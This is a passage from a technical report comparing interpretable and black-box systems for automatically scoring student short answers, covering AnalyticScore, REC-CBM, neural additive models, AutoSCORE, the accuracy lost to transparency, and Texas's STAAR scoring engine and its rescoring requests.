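- t₁ + t₂ < θ₂, because a second trait earns nothing extra;
- t₁ + d ≥ θ₂, because a trait with a detail earns 2 points;
- d < θ₁, because a detail alone earns 0.

The second and third conditions together make d larger than t₂, and therefore larger than θ₁. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no set of weights can score all these answers correctly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may miss the logic of complex items and suggest replacing it with other steps that a person can still follow. For item 7, a written rule that counts details only when a trait is present would be enough.

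### Passing the labelling to a smaller model

Labelling is expensive because it requires many comparisons. The training answers for the ten ASAP-SAS items produce about 226,000 answer-statement pairs. At three or more runs per pair, a commercial model would have to run at least 678,000 times.

Kim and colleagues reduced this cost through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's output. They sampled 10,000 pairs, less than 5 per cent of the total, and had OpenAI's o4-mini label them using the same voting rule. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the outputs that matched the winning label, using a version of low-rank adaptation that saves memory by compressing the original model.

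The small model was much worse at labelling before this training. Afterwards, the system's scores agreed with human raters about as well as when GPT-4.1-mini did the labelling. An agency can run the small model on its own computers, which avoids a charge for every comparison and keeps student answers private. But the 10,000 training pairs came from the same ten items as the test answers, so a new item might require more training.

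### Neural additive models

A neural additive model measures on a continuous scale how similar an answer is to each idea, and a separate small neural network learns how much each similarity should count. Condor and Pardos (2024) tried this in *Explainable Automatic Grading with Neural Additive Models*, using a middle school science question about how the pitch of a tapped glass full of water compares with that of an empty one, and why.

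One transparent scorer uses 34 phrases and 28 single words chosen from the rubric, including mistakes such as "sound bounces". It splits each answer into every sequence of one to five consecutive words, which gives 190 sequences for a 40-word answer. It converts each sequence and each rubric item into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each rubric item, it then records the similarity to the closest sequence, which gives 62 similarities per answer.

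Each similarity goes into its own network, and the model adds the results:

g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₆₂(x₆₂)

In this formula, x is a similarity, f is the function its network has learned, and β is a constant. E[y] is the expected outcome, and g converts it to a scale on which the contributions can be added. The question has five possible ratings, so each phrase has one function for each rating.

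Each network uses only one phrase, so a developer can plot its function as a curve. The curve for "the density is different" shows how the chance of the top rating changes with an answer's similarity to that phrase. These curves are the scoring procedure itself, whereas a surrogate only approximates it. Condor and Pardos also tried ordinary logistic regression on the same features. It is easier to interpret because each feature has a fixed weight, but it agreed less closely with the raters.

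Some curves had sharp jumps, so a tiny difference in wording could noticeably change a feature's contribution. Condor and Pardos suspect the true relationships are smoother and suggest training the model to produce smoother curves. The model also had very few answers to learn from in some parts of the curves.

A teacher can inspect the chosen phrases and the curves but would struggle to correct a similarity value, because nobody can tell from reading an answer whether the value should be 0.7 or 0.8. The word "higher" was also among the most influential features, although a student who wrongly thinks the full glass makes the higher sound would use it too. The feature "pitch higher in full glass" is meant to catch that mistake, but phrases with opposite meanings can have similar numerical representations.

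### Concept bottlenecks and REC-CBM

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that predicts a set of named concepts before making its final prediction. An image model might first predict whether a bird has a red wing and a hooked beak, then predict the species. In the strict form, the final step receives only the concepts, so a person can correct one and recompute the result. AnalyticScore uses the same principle, with statements as its concepts.

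Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REC-CBM*, adapted the design to grading, using general criteria that apply to many questions. For short answers in computer science, the eight criteria are factual correctness, coverage of key ideas, terminology, clarity, relevance, depth of understanding, elaboration and fluency, each with three levels. Three experts wrote the criteria, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the answers, and the experts reviewed the labels. The finished scorer works as follows:

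1. A language model reads the question, the student's answer and the reference answer. It weights the words separately for each criterion, so terminology and clarity can depend on different parts of the text.
2. It estimates the probability of each level and calculates the average. If levels 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the average is 1.5, or 0.75 of the maximum.
3. A correction layer treats these results as imperfect measurements. It reduces the less reliable ones and can adjust each result in light of related criteria.
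4. The model multiplies the corrected results by learned weights and adds them up separately for each possible grade. The grade with the highest total wins.

If the criteria are unrelated, the third step uses a simple formula:

corrected result = result × V / (V + N)

If the variance of the measurement errors is a third of the variance of the true values, a result of 0.75 becomes 0.56. The full version uses a table of 64 numbers to account for relationships among the eight criteria. But the third and fourth steps use only multiplication and addition, so a developer could combine them into 48 weights, one for each pair of a criterion and one of the six grades. A person could then repeat the whole calculation from criteria to grade.

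The steps that produce the criterion results are opaque, but a person can replace the results. Zhao and colleagues did this for the computer science answers. Supplying correct results on two criteria raised the share of correct grades from 70 to 75 per cent, and supplying deliberately wrong results on four lowered it to about 28 per cent, which shows that the grade depends on the criteria.

The gain from correct labels was probably small because the researchers replaced the results in which the model was most confident, and many of those may already have been right. A teacher would be more likely to correct a doubtful result. The correction layer also treats a person's label as another imperfect measurement and reduces its effect, which doesn't suit appeals, where a teacher's correction should normally count in full.

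Developers can reuse general criteria for new questions of the same kind. These criteria are less useful for explaining a particular score, because a student who reads "partial coverage" does not learn that the answer is missing the change from vapour to liquid. Disputes about depth of understanding are also harder to settle than disputes about whether the answer mentions vapour.

### AutoSCORE's two agents

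*AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses prompted language models for both extraction and scoring. The extraction agent reads the rubric and fills in a structured record of what the answer contains. The scoring agent then uses that record to choose a score.

For example, one science item awards its full 3 points for a valid conclusion and two ways to improve the experiment. The scorer records whether the student's answer has a valid conclusion, quotes the suggested improvements and counts them. A teacher can compare each entry with the answer and correct the entry if it is wrong.

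The scoring agent also receives the original answer so that it can catch mistakes in the record. Its score may therefore depend on something the record leaves out, even if the record is correct. A person could read the record and assign a score independently, but could not repeat the agent's calculation. A developer could test how much the score depends on the record by changing one entry and running the agent again.

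For this rubric, simple arithmetic could replace the scoring agent, giving one point for a valid conclusion and one for each improvement, up to two. A person could then repeat the final step exactly, but every mistake in the record would affect the sum. The extraction agent counted the improvements to the experimental design correctly in 72 per cent of the 258 science answers checked. With access to the original answer, the scoring agent may be able to correct some of the wrong counts, but its score would not be traceable.

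### Pearson's rules for mathematics

The scorer that Hellman, Andrade and Habermehl (2023) developed at the testing company Pearson uses no language model at all. *Scalable and Explainable Automated Scoring for Open-Ended Constructed Response Math Word Problems* describes how it scores written solutions to word problems through four levels of rules:

- A **rule** looks for a piece of mathematics, such as 2 × 16, and recognises equivalent forms such as 16 × 2. It can also look for a pattern of words.
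- A **group** is present if any of its rules matches, so 2 × 16 and 16 + 16 can count as the same working.
- A piece of **evidence** is present if all its groups are.
- A **trait** earns 1 point if any of its positive evidence is present and none of its negative evidence is.

The score is the sum of the points earned for each trait. In an example item, someone buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 slices each. Students earn one point for the answer 48, one for showing how many slices each size provides, and one for showing 32 + 16. A student who writes "16 + 16 = 32 and 2 × 8 = 16, so he eats 48" gets 2 points, and the program can report that the final addition is missing.

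A transparent scorer can use negative evidence to catch correct results reached in the wrong way. For example, if the task is to divide 4 by 2, a student could also get 2 by subtracting, so a rule that finds "4 − 2" in the answer can withhold the point.

Experts can write the rules by hand, or a program can search for them using a method called simulated annealing. The search begins with up to 500 mathematical expressions and 50 words that help predict scores. It repeatedly adds, removes, replaces or moves a rule and keeps changes that improve the results. It sometimes also keeps changes that worsen them, though less often as the search continues, so that it does not settle too early on mediocre rules.

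A person can inspect, repeat and replace every step of the finished scorer. But the automatic search uses human scores but not the rubric, so a trait it creates may not match any one part of the rubric. The program's explanation would then correctly show how it calculated the score, but wouldn't give a reason that a teacher would accept. Hand-written rules avoid this problem but take more work.

The method depends on rubrics that add up separate yes-or-no parts to get the score, and Hellman and colleagues doubt that it would work well on its own for other items. It also needs a rule for every acceptable wording. Writing these rules is manageable for 2 × 16 but much harder for a science explanation, where a rule that matches "vapour" and "liquid" would miss "turn into drops".

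### Whether the opacity has only moved

A language model is better at recognising unexpected wording, but nobody can follow how it decides that "turn into drops" is only a partial paraphrase. Critics can therefore object that AnalyticScore has moved the opacity from the score to the labels. People can follow how it calculates a score from the labels, but the labels themselves are as hard to explain as a black-box scorer's judgements.

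Each label is a narrow claim about the student's text, so a teacher can check it with only the statement and the answer, without knowing how the model works. A black-box score of 1 gives the teacher nothing so specific to check. This argument is convincing for an individual appeal, provided that people can agree on the correct label.

Kim and colleagues tested this with seven people, including two of the study's authors, who labelled 50 pairs from each of the three subject areas. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.67 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The fine-tuned Llama matched their majority label well when there was no paraphrase (F1 of 0.91 to 0.97) and fairly well for full paraphrases (0.61 to 0.89). For partial paraphrases, F1 was only 0.17 to 0.26.

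The published intervals for these estimates are too narrow. Some are only 0.01 wide, which is implausible for 50 pairs. The weakness on partial paraphrases still matters because a partial-paraphrase label can decide a score, as in the example of the drops. Removing the middle label would make the labels easier to check but would also remove a way of recognising incomplete ideas.

Labels that look correct can still carry information they are not supposed to contain, which is called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model whose concept "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps it predict that a person is male. In a scorer, the label for factual correctness might also reflect the answer's length or fluency. A teacher who checked the label against the answer could easily miss this.

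*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) links leakage to models that pass on probabilities instead of definite labels. The difference between 1.37 and 1.42 can carry extra information, even though a reader would take both to mean "partial". Definite yes-or-no labels can also leak, but less, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025). AnalyticScore is therefore at lower risk than REC-CBM, which passes continuous values to its final steps. REC-CBM reduces the risk by freezing the part that predicts the criteria before training the part that predicts the grade.

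Developers can test for leakage by using concepts that should be irrelevant to the result. In AnalyticScore, they could try to predict scores from labels for irrelevant statements, once with human labels and once with the model's. If the model's labels predicted the scores better, they would probably contain information about something else, such as the general quality of the writing.

Some evidence suggests that language models have trouble separating one quality of writing from another. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined 25 models as they scored English writing by college students in Taiwan. They made good responses worse in one respect, such as grammar, and compared the models' internal numbers for the original and altered versions to find a "grammar direction". They then shifted the numbers in that direction and measured the change in score.

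If the models judged grammar separately, the grammar direction should have affected a response with damaged grammar clearly more than, for example, the vocabulary direction did. The difference was only about 2 per cent of the effect. This resembles the halo effect in human rating, where a good overall impression raises the ratings for separate qualities. But the models were small, had not been trained to follow instructions, and gave overall scores, so the result is only indirect evidence about labels for narrow statements.

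A scorer's design can limit how much such errors change the score. Huang and colleagues describe how the Duolingo English Test lets each feature from a language model affect only one part of the writing score. AnalyticScore has a similar safeguard, because one wrong label can change the sum only by the difference between two weights. In the invented example, mistaking a partial paraphrase of the second statement for a full one adds 0.5. A general preference for fluent writing could still shift many labels in the same direction.

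Correcting only some of the wrong labels can also make a correct score wrong. Suppose the model labels the first statement full and the second none, but the correct labels are the reverse. The sum is 1.2 when it should be 0.9, and both give a score of 1. Correcting only the first label lowers the score to 0, and correcting only the second raises it to 2. A reviewer should therefore check every label before changing the score.

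Leakage can make this problem worse. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studied models that pass extra, unnamed information to the final step along with the concepts. It proved that correcting concepts in these models can increase the average error by any amount, even when two proposed safeguards hold almost exactly. Training the models to avoid errors after each correction, as well as after all of them, greatly reduced the harm. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) found that its measures of leakage strongly predicted how models responded to corrections.

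Checking the labels cannot reveal an idea missing from the list of statements. For example, a student might correctly explain that cold air holds less moisture, but that answer may be too rare for the extraction step to include. The score could then be too low even if every label is correct. To find such gaps, developers have to compare the list with the rubric and read the answers that human raters scored much higher than the system did.

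## The accuracy lost by transparent scorers

The accuracy lost by a transparent scorer is the difference between its agreement with human raters and that of the best black-box scorer on the same items. The most direct estimate for short answers comes from Kim and colleagues, who ran AnalyticScore, a transparent scorer, and several black-box models on the same test answers to all ten ASAP-SAS items. AnalyticScore reached an average QWK of 0.72, about 0.06 below the 0.78 reached by the best single black-box model, Llama fine-tuned with the rubric.

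### AnalyticScore item by item

The table shows results for AnalyticScore with GPT-4.1-mini labeling the answers. The version with the small distilled Llama averaged 0.71. The last two columns compare AnalyticScore with whichever of five fine-tuned models did best on each item.

| Item | AnalyticScore | Llama with rubric | Loss | Best fine-tuned model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (science) | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
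| 2 (science) | 0.86 | 0.80 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 5 (science) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| 6 (science) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| 10 (science) | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 3 (informational) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 4 (informational) | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 9 (informational) | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 7 (literature) | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
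| 8 (literature) | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

On item 2, AnalyticScore matched the best black-box model and beat Llama by 0.06, but on item 4 it scored 0.18 lower. Item 4 has the smallest test set, with 295 answers, but the loss is probably not due to chance, because the distilled version also scored 0.59 and every fine-tuned model reached at least 0.70. Without item 4, the average loss against Llama would be 0.05.

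Compared with the best model in each subject area, AnalyticScore lost 0.04 in science, 0.08 in informational reading and 0.09 in literature. This ranking is tentative because, with only two to five items per area, Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant differences within any area. The average loss against Llama is also uncertain. Its 95 per cent interval would run from about 0.02 to 0.11 if the ten items were a random sample of similar questions.

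The 0.06 loss in QWK, from 0.78 to 0.72, means roughly a quarter more weighted disagreement with the raters, because 1 − QWK is the weighted disagreement divided by the amount expected by chance. On item 4, the increase is nearly 80 per cent.

The lower accuracy also reduces the number of items a programme could score by machine. Llama with the rubric reaches the usual QWK threshold of 0.70 on eight items, and AnalyticScore does so on five. If QWK must also be within 0.10 of the agreement between human raters, Llama passes on five items and AnalyticScore on two.

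The black-box model scores 0.10 below the human raters, who average 0.88, so on these figures replacing AnalyticScore with it would close less than half of the gap to human agreement. In literature, the best black-box model is 0.22 below the raters, and AnalyticScore is another 0.09 lower. In informational reading, the black-box model is only 0.03 below them, so most of AnalyticScore's shortfall there comes from transparency. These comparisons depend on the published human figures, which may be too high for some items.

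AnalyticScore beat prompted GPT-4.1 by 0.09 on average and on eight of the ten items. The largest difference was 0.27, on item 7. A programme with enough scored answers therefore need not choose an opaque prompted model for the sake of accuracy. The result does not show that transparency improves agreement, because AnalyticScore learned its weights from more than 1,000 scored answers per item, while GPT-4.1 was given 30 or 40.

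### How the estimate depends on the black box

In the abstract of their July 2026 study, Kim and colleagues described AnalyticScore as within 0.06 of the "uninterpretable SOTA" (state of the art), by which they meant the best single model in their own experiment. AnalyticScore scored 0.03 below BERT and 0.04 below Llama without the rubric.

It is arguably fairer to compare AnalyticScore with Llama without the rubric, because AnalyticScore does not use the rubric either. About 0.02 of the 0.06 gap therefore comes from Llama's access to the rubric, and developers might recover some of it by writing statements based on the rubric.

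The estimated loss of accuracy would be larger with stronger black-box models. A programme that used the best fine-tuned model for each item would gain about 0.08 over AnalyticScore, though that figure is slightly too high because the best models are chosen by their test results. One of Ormerod's 2022 ensembles averaged 0.80, which also implies a loss of about 0.08. The largest model that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned has 8 billion parameters, and the comparison did not include newer methods, such as the rubric-retrieval scorer that Sun and colleagues tested in October 2026.

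A better language model could also improve AnalyticScore's labels, so the gap need not grow as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that o4-mini's labels agreed with people's more closely than GPT-4.1-mini's did in science and informational reading, but they did not report how well AnalyticScore scores answers when it uses o4-mini's labels.

The estimated loss also depends on the definition of transparency. The feature-based system that Higgins and colleagues built in 2014 appears to outperform AnalyticScore, with a QWK of 0.768. A person could read many of its features but could not realistically repeat the calculation that combined them. The loss of 0.06 applies to a scorer that a teacher can check and correct step by step, and a programme that only wanted readable features might lose much less.

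### Results for other transparent scorers

Other developers have compared their transparent scorers with black boxes, but on different data and against weaker or less comparable baselines. The table gives each system's main results. QWK has a maximum of 1, and accuracy is the percentage of answers given the correct grade.

| Transparent scorer | Answers | Measure | Transparent | Black box | Difference |
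|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural additive model | One question on sound | QWK | 0.72 | 0.75 (DeBERTa) | −0.03 |
| Neural additive model | Five ASAP-SAS science items | QWK | 0.65 | 0.72 (DeBERTa) | −0.07 |
| REC-CBM | Computer science | Accuracy | 74.6 | 74.1 (T5) | +0.5 |
| REC-CBM | School essays | Accuracy | 64.2 | 62.0 (RoBERTa) | +2.2 |
| REC-CBM | Reading comprehension | Accuracy | 64.2 | 62.4 (RoBERTa) | +1.8 |
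| AutoSCORE | ASAP-SAS science item | QWK | 0.72 | 0.70 (prompted GPT-4o) | +0.02 |
| AutoSCORE | ASAP-SAS biology item | QWK | 0.74 | 0.68 (prompted GPT-4o) | +0.06 |
| AutoSCORE | ASAP-SAS reading item | QWK | 0.63 | 0.54 (prompted GPT-4o) | +0.09 |

The neural additive model lost agreement with human graders on both data sets. Condor and Pardos found neither loss statistically significant, but their test compared only five repetitions of the experiment and could easily miss a real difference. The test was also one-sided. They report the model's advantage over ordinary logistic regression on the sound question as significant, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 limit.

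Condor and Pardos's black box, DeBERTa, may also have scored lower than it could have. They report a learning rate of 0.0007, more than 20 times the rate Kim and colleagues used for the same family of models. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes a model, and Zhao and colleagues found that their models worked best with rates between 0.00001 and 0.0001. DeBERTa averaged 0.72 on the science items for Condor and Pardos and 0.81 for Kim and colleagues. Part of the difference could be because Condor and Pardos trained on half of the answers at a time and pooled the five items. If a better-trained DeBERTa had reached 0.81, the loss would have been 0.16 instead of 0.07.

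The results for REC-CBM seem to show that a scorer can be transparent without losing accuracy. Zhao and colleagues built it on five different language models and tested each version on three data sets. It graded more answers correctly than ordinary fine-tuning of the same language model in 14 of the 15 comparisons, and had a higher macro-F1 in 12. Even a plain concept bottleneck, without REC-CBM's additions, lost only about one percentage point on average on the computer science answers.

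However, the transparent scorers were trained on a label for each criterion, while the black boxes were trained only on the final grade. An ordinary RoBERTa trained to predict both might have improved just as much. The computer science result is also very close. A tenth of that data set is only 227 answers, so half a percentage point is about one answer. None of the fine-tuned black boxes was a large language model. The prompted large language models did too badly on the computer science answers to be a useful standard, and one graded just 7 per cent correctly.

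AutoSCORE's gains have a similar limitation because Wang and colleagues compared it only with the same language model prompted once for a score. With GPT-4o, recording the parts of an answer before scoring it helped on all three short-answer items. Results were mixed for two open-weight Llama models, with QWK falling in three of six short-answer tests. Both Llama models did worse with AutoSCORE on the biology item, which mainly requires counting correct processes.

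AutoSCORE can be roughly compared with fine-tuned models because the 4,871 short answers in the study match the combined training sets for items 2, 5 and 9. On the test answers to those items, Kim and colleagues' Llama with the rubric reached 0.80, 0.85 and 0.84, while AutoSCORE with GPT-4o reached 0.72, 0.74 and 0.63 on the training answers. Structured prompting may therefore improve on plain prompting and still be 0.08 to 0.21 below a fine-tuned black-box model. Part of that gap comes from the lack of training rather than the design. AutoSCORE's scoring agent also reads the whole answer, so its results cannot show how much accuracy a fully traceable score would lose.

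### Earlier comparisons in science

Riordan, Bichler and colleagues (2020) compared readable features with neural networks before prompted models became common. Their paper, *An empirical investigation of neural methods for content scoring of science explanations*, tested three kinds of scorer on middle school answers about sound, photosynthesis, solar ovens and insulation. The feature-based scorer, which recorded the words and pairs of words in each answer, had an average QWK of 0.69 over the four items, compared with 0.75 for BERT, a difference close to the one Kim and colleagues found. Its features were readable, but it combined them in a non-linear way that a person could not follow, so it was not strictly a transparent scorer.

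About half of the difference may have come from how the scorer turned its predictions into whole scores. Before rounding, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.76 with human scores, compared with 0.79 for BERT's. Better cut-offs might therefore have recovered some of the lost QWK without making the scorer less readable.

The gap was larger when the same scorers judged separate aspects of an answer, such as whether a student used the right scientific ideas. Average QWK over eight such scores was 0.52 for the feature-based scorer and 0.66 for BERT. Most of these data sets had only about 600 answers, and in some of them about 80 per cent of answers had the lowest score. Riordan and colleagues suggest that BERT's earlier training on general text helped make up for the lack of data. A programme with few scored answers may therefore lose more accuracy by using readable features, unless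 a language model extracts them.

Condor and Pardos later used the sound question, with almost the same number of answers. BERT reached 0.77 on it, compared with 0.72 for their neural additive model. BERT was trained on more answers, but the result is another sign that an estimated loss of 0.03 is too low for that model.

*Coding energy knowledge in constructed responses with explainable NLP models* (Gombert, Di Mitri and colleagues, 2022) studied the trade-off more directly. The researchers collected 2,835 German answers from 305 students in grades 7 to 9, and coders marked whether each answer contained particular ideas about energy. The researchers trained a German version of BERT and five models that used readable features. The table shows average F1 for ideas that were present and absent, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives the percentage of maps that the model reproduced exactly,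 where each map shows which ideas a student had connected across several answers.

| Model | Present | Absent | Maps fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| German BERT, large | 91.0 | 90.2 | 54% |
| Random forest | 86.9 | 86.4 | 51% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 86.2 | 87.0 | 50% |
| Logistic regression | 84.3 | 86.6 | 46% |
| Decision tree | 81.0 | 83.3 | 37% |

The explainable boosting machine adds up a separate contribution from each feature, as a neural additive model does. It lost 3 to 5 points compared with BERT, while the single decision tree lost 7 to 10. For the best readable model on each idea, the loss ranged from 1 point for naming electric energy to more than 8 for recognising signs of it. Small losses on single ideas built up when the researchers combined the results to assess what a student knew.

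Gombert and colleagues also examined whether the models relied on the right evidence. Both kinds of model learned the same bad shortcuts, such as treating the words "radiant energy" as a sign that the student had mentioned electric energy, because the two often occur together. When the researchers hid the passages that coders had marked as evidence, BERT missed 65 per cent of the ideas it had previously identified correctly, and the explainable boosting machine missed 56 per cent. When they hid everything else instead, BERT missed 18 per cent and the boosting machine 26 per cent.

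So the readable model relied less on the evidence people considered relevant and more on the surrounding text. Its readability made such faults easier to find but did not prevent them.

### Agreement on the labels

An explanation from AnalyticScore consists mainly of labels, so a wrong label makes the explanation wrong even if the score is right. Kim and colleagues checked 50 answer-statement pairs per subject area, comparing the labels from GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and distilled Llama with those of the human annotators, who had not seen the machine labels. This table gives the approximate QWK between each model's labels and the annotators' majority label.

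| Labelling model | Science | Informational reading | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Distilled Llama | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

Most of these values are high, partly because between 70 and 86 per cent of pairs have no match and are usually easy to label. Like distilled Llama, the other two models were weak on partial matches. In science, GPT-4.1-mini labelled pairs as partial matches more than three times as often as people did, and its F1 on partial matches was only about 0.2. Even o4-mini, the best labeller in two of the areas, had an F1 of about 0.1 on partial matches in literature.

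AnalyticScore had the same average QWK of 0.60 on the literature items with distilled Llama as with GPT-4.1-mini, even though distilled Llama agreed with people far more closely.

The difference between the labellers may be due to chance in the sampling. Kim and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of pairs that GPT-4.1-mini had labelled "full", "partial" and "none", then weighted the results by how common each label was. About 17 pairs therefore represented the 87 per cent of literature pairs that the model had labelled "none", and each counted for about 5 per cent of the total. The published percentages are consistent with people having labelled just one of those pairs "full". In that case QWK would be 0.54, almost exactly the published value. If people had agreed with the model on that single pair, QWK would have been about 0.86.

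But a real difference in label quality might not show up in the scores either. AnalyticScore learns its weights from the labelling model's own output, so the weights can compensate for consistent mistakes. Suppose the model always labels "turn into drops" as a partial match for the change from vapour to liquid, while people would call it a full match. If answers with that label usually earned high human scores, training would give the partial label a high weight. The scores would then be right, but students would read that they had only partly explained the change.

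REC-CBM's grades can be fairly accurate even when many of the levels it assigns to individual criteria are wrong. On the computer science answers, its best version chose the correct grade 75 per cent of the time and the correct level for 74 per cent of the criteria. With eight criteria, its explanation of a grade would contain about two errors on average.

Good agreement on scores therefore does not prove that the explanations are correct. A programme that shows labels to students needs to check those labels separately, using enough pairs per item that one unusual answer cannot change the result.

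### Where the agreement is lost

AnalyticScore could lose agreement with human graders because its list lacks a relevant statement, the language model labels an answer wrongly, or a sum of weights cannot reproduce the rubric. Kim and colleagues did not set out to separate these causes, but some of their results give clues about them.

Poor labels can lower agreement with human graders. With the same statements and scoring formula, average QWK was 0.58 when Llama labelled the answers without further training and 0.71 after distillation. The researchers also built a simplified version of the neural additive model that used AnalyticScore's statements but compared them with answers by numerical similarity, and it averaged 0.56. Labelling may matter less once it is reasonably good, since using GPT-4.1-mini instead of distilled Llama changed the average by 0.01. The two models could still share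 mistakes that lower QWK in both versions.

The additive formula cannot explain all of the lost accuracy. No set of weights can reproduce the rubric for item 7, yet the loss on that item was 0.11, the same as on item 10 and well below the 0.18 on item 4.

On item 4, the problem probably arises before the final sum. GPT-4.1 scored 0.65 with only 30 examples, while AnalyticScore reached 0.59 after training on 1,308 scored answers. The labels may omit something that GPT-4.1 could find in the full text. The list might lack an important idea, or the rule that an implied idea counts as no match might be too strict for this question.

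An experiment could measure each cause by changing one part of the system at a time, retraining the weights and scoring the same test answers:

| Change | A rise in agreement would point to |
|---|---|
| Replace the model's labels with people's | Wrong labels |
| Keep the labels but replace the sum with a flexible model, such as a random forest | The additive formula |
| Have experts add statements from the rubric and from badly scored answers | Missing statements |

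The researchers would also have to test the changes in combination, since a new statement helps only if the model labels it correctly. That makes eight versions, including the original. Replacing the formula would need no new human work. Labelling the 295 test answers to item 4 against 15 statements by hand would take one person around 90 hours, based on the roughly three hours that Kim and colleagues' annotators took for 150 pairs. Retraining the weights would require labels for other answers as well.

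If a gap remained after all three changes, the black box would be using something in the answers that the statements do not capture. This could be a sound but unusual argument, or length or fluent writing, which raters may reward even though the rubric does not. Researchers could test for length by adding the word count to AnalyticScore's final sum. If that narrowed the gap, the programme would have good reason to accept the lower agreement rather than try to raise it.

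## Use in official tests: what rescoring and audits show

Texas has used software to score written answers in its official school tests since December 2023. A live programme produces human scores for a random sample of real answers and complaints from schools that a wrong score could harm, evidence that a benchmark cannot provide.

### The Texas scoring engine

The State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR) include short-answer questions in reading, writing, science and social studies, and essays in the reading and English tests. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that an automated scoring engine first scores every answer written in English. At least 25 per cent then go to trained raters, whose scores replace the engine's. People score all the Spanish tests.

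The engine is a supervised scorer built by a contractor, Cambium Assessment. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how it scores reading and writing. For each short-answer item, Cambium trains two models on measures of grammar, spelling, complexity and meaning, and combines their outputs with a logistic regression. During the testing season, it retrains the models on newly scored answers and rescores every answer with them.

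The engine differs from ChatGPT in that it was trained on scored answers to each item. State officials instead distinguish the two by pointing out that the engine does not "learn" from one response to the next, but a prompted chatbot's weights do not change between answers either.

The system sends answers to people for three reasons:

- It picks about 10 per cent at random, to check the engine.
- It flags unusual answers, such as those full of words that were absent from the training answers.
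- It flags the tenth of answers on which the engine's estimated chance of matching a human score is lowest.

In spring 2024, people gave the final score to about 28 per cent of the 9.7 million reading and writing answers. Simple rules gave others a 0 without human review. For example, an essay got 0 if it had fewer than nine words or if at least 80 per cent of it was copied from the test. Such rules gave a 0 to about one essay in ten and fewer than one short answer in fifty.

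### What the random sample showed

The random sample is the best evidence of the engine's accuracy, because nobody hand-picked the answers and the raters did not see the engine's scores. The table gives averages for the eight reading items scored from 0 to 2, which most resemble the reading items in ASAP-SAS.

| | Random sample | Low-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement, two raters | 76% | 69% |
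| Exact agreement, engine and human score | 79% | 60% |
| QWK, two raters | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| QWK, engine and human score | 0.80 | 0.54 |

On ordinary answers, the engine agreed with the human score slightly better than two raters agreed with each other. This comparison slightly favours the engine, because an expert had settled the human score wherever two raters disagreed, and up to a third of the sampled answers to an item had also been used to retrain or validate that item's model. Cambium ran this evaluation of its own engine.

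The confidence check evidently works, because the engine did much worse than a second rater on the flagged answers. Removing those answers from the average suggests the engine would match a human score on about 83 per cent of the reading answers it kept. Roughly one student in six would therefore get a different score on such an answer if a person scored it, though in many of those cases a second person would disagree with the first.

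However, the check flags the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence on every item, regardless of how accurately the engine scores that item. In grade 4, the engine matched the human score on 72 per cent of answers to the reading question and 97 per cent of answers to the sentence-rewriting question, but the check flagged similar shares of each, at 17 and 15 per cent. A threshold based on the expected number of wrong scores would send more answers to the reading question to human graders.

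The study found no sign that the engine was generally harsher than people on short answers. The largest difference in means was on the grade 3 reading item, where the engine's scores averaged 0.91 and the human scores averaged 0.81. For students still learning English, average QWK on the eight items was 0.80, the same as for all students, but one item did not meet the limit for exact agreement in this group.

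### Why rescoring requests give no error rate

A district or parent who doubts a score can ask for a person to score the answer again. Requests on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, as Menchaca reported in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026). The state raised more than 13,300 reading scores after the 2026 reviews, about twice as many as the year before. The engine had given 58 per cent of the original scores, and people had given the other 42 per cent.

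Districts have good reasons to choose carefully which answers they contest, so dividing 13,300 by 64,489 does not show that 21 per cent of all scores were wrong. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) reports that a district pays $50 for each test whose score does not change. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests and 34 per cent of the scores rose, so the others could have cost it almost $170,000. Another district, North East, looked at its students' scores and decided that requests would not help them or its schools' ratings.

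A low score is also likely to rise on a second reading, even if the first scorer was as good as any other. On the reading items in the 2024 study, two raters gave different scores to 24 per cent of answers. If rises and falls were equally common, about 12 per cent of randomly chosen answers would gain a point or more from a new rater. The share would be higher among answers a district chose because their scores looked too low.

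The share of rescoring requests that raised a score also seems to have fallen, from about 31 to 21 per cent if the number of raised scores doubled while requests tripled. The additional requests were probably weaker on average, which fits the explanation from Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, that more districts had learned about the process.

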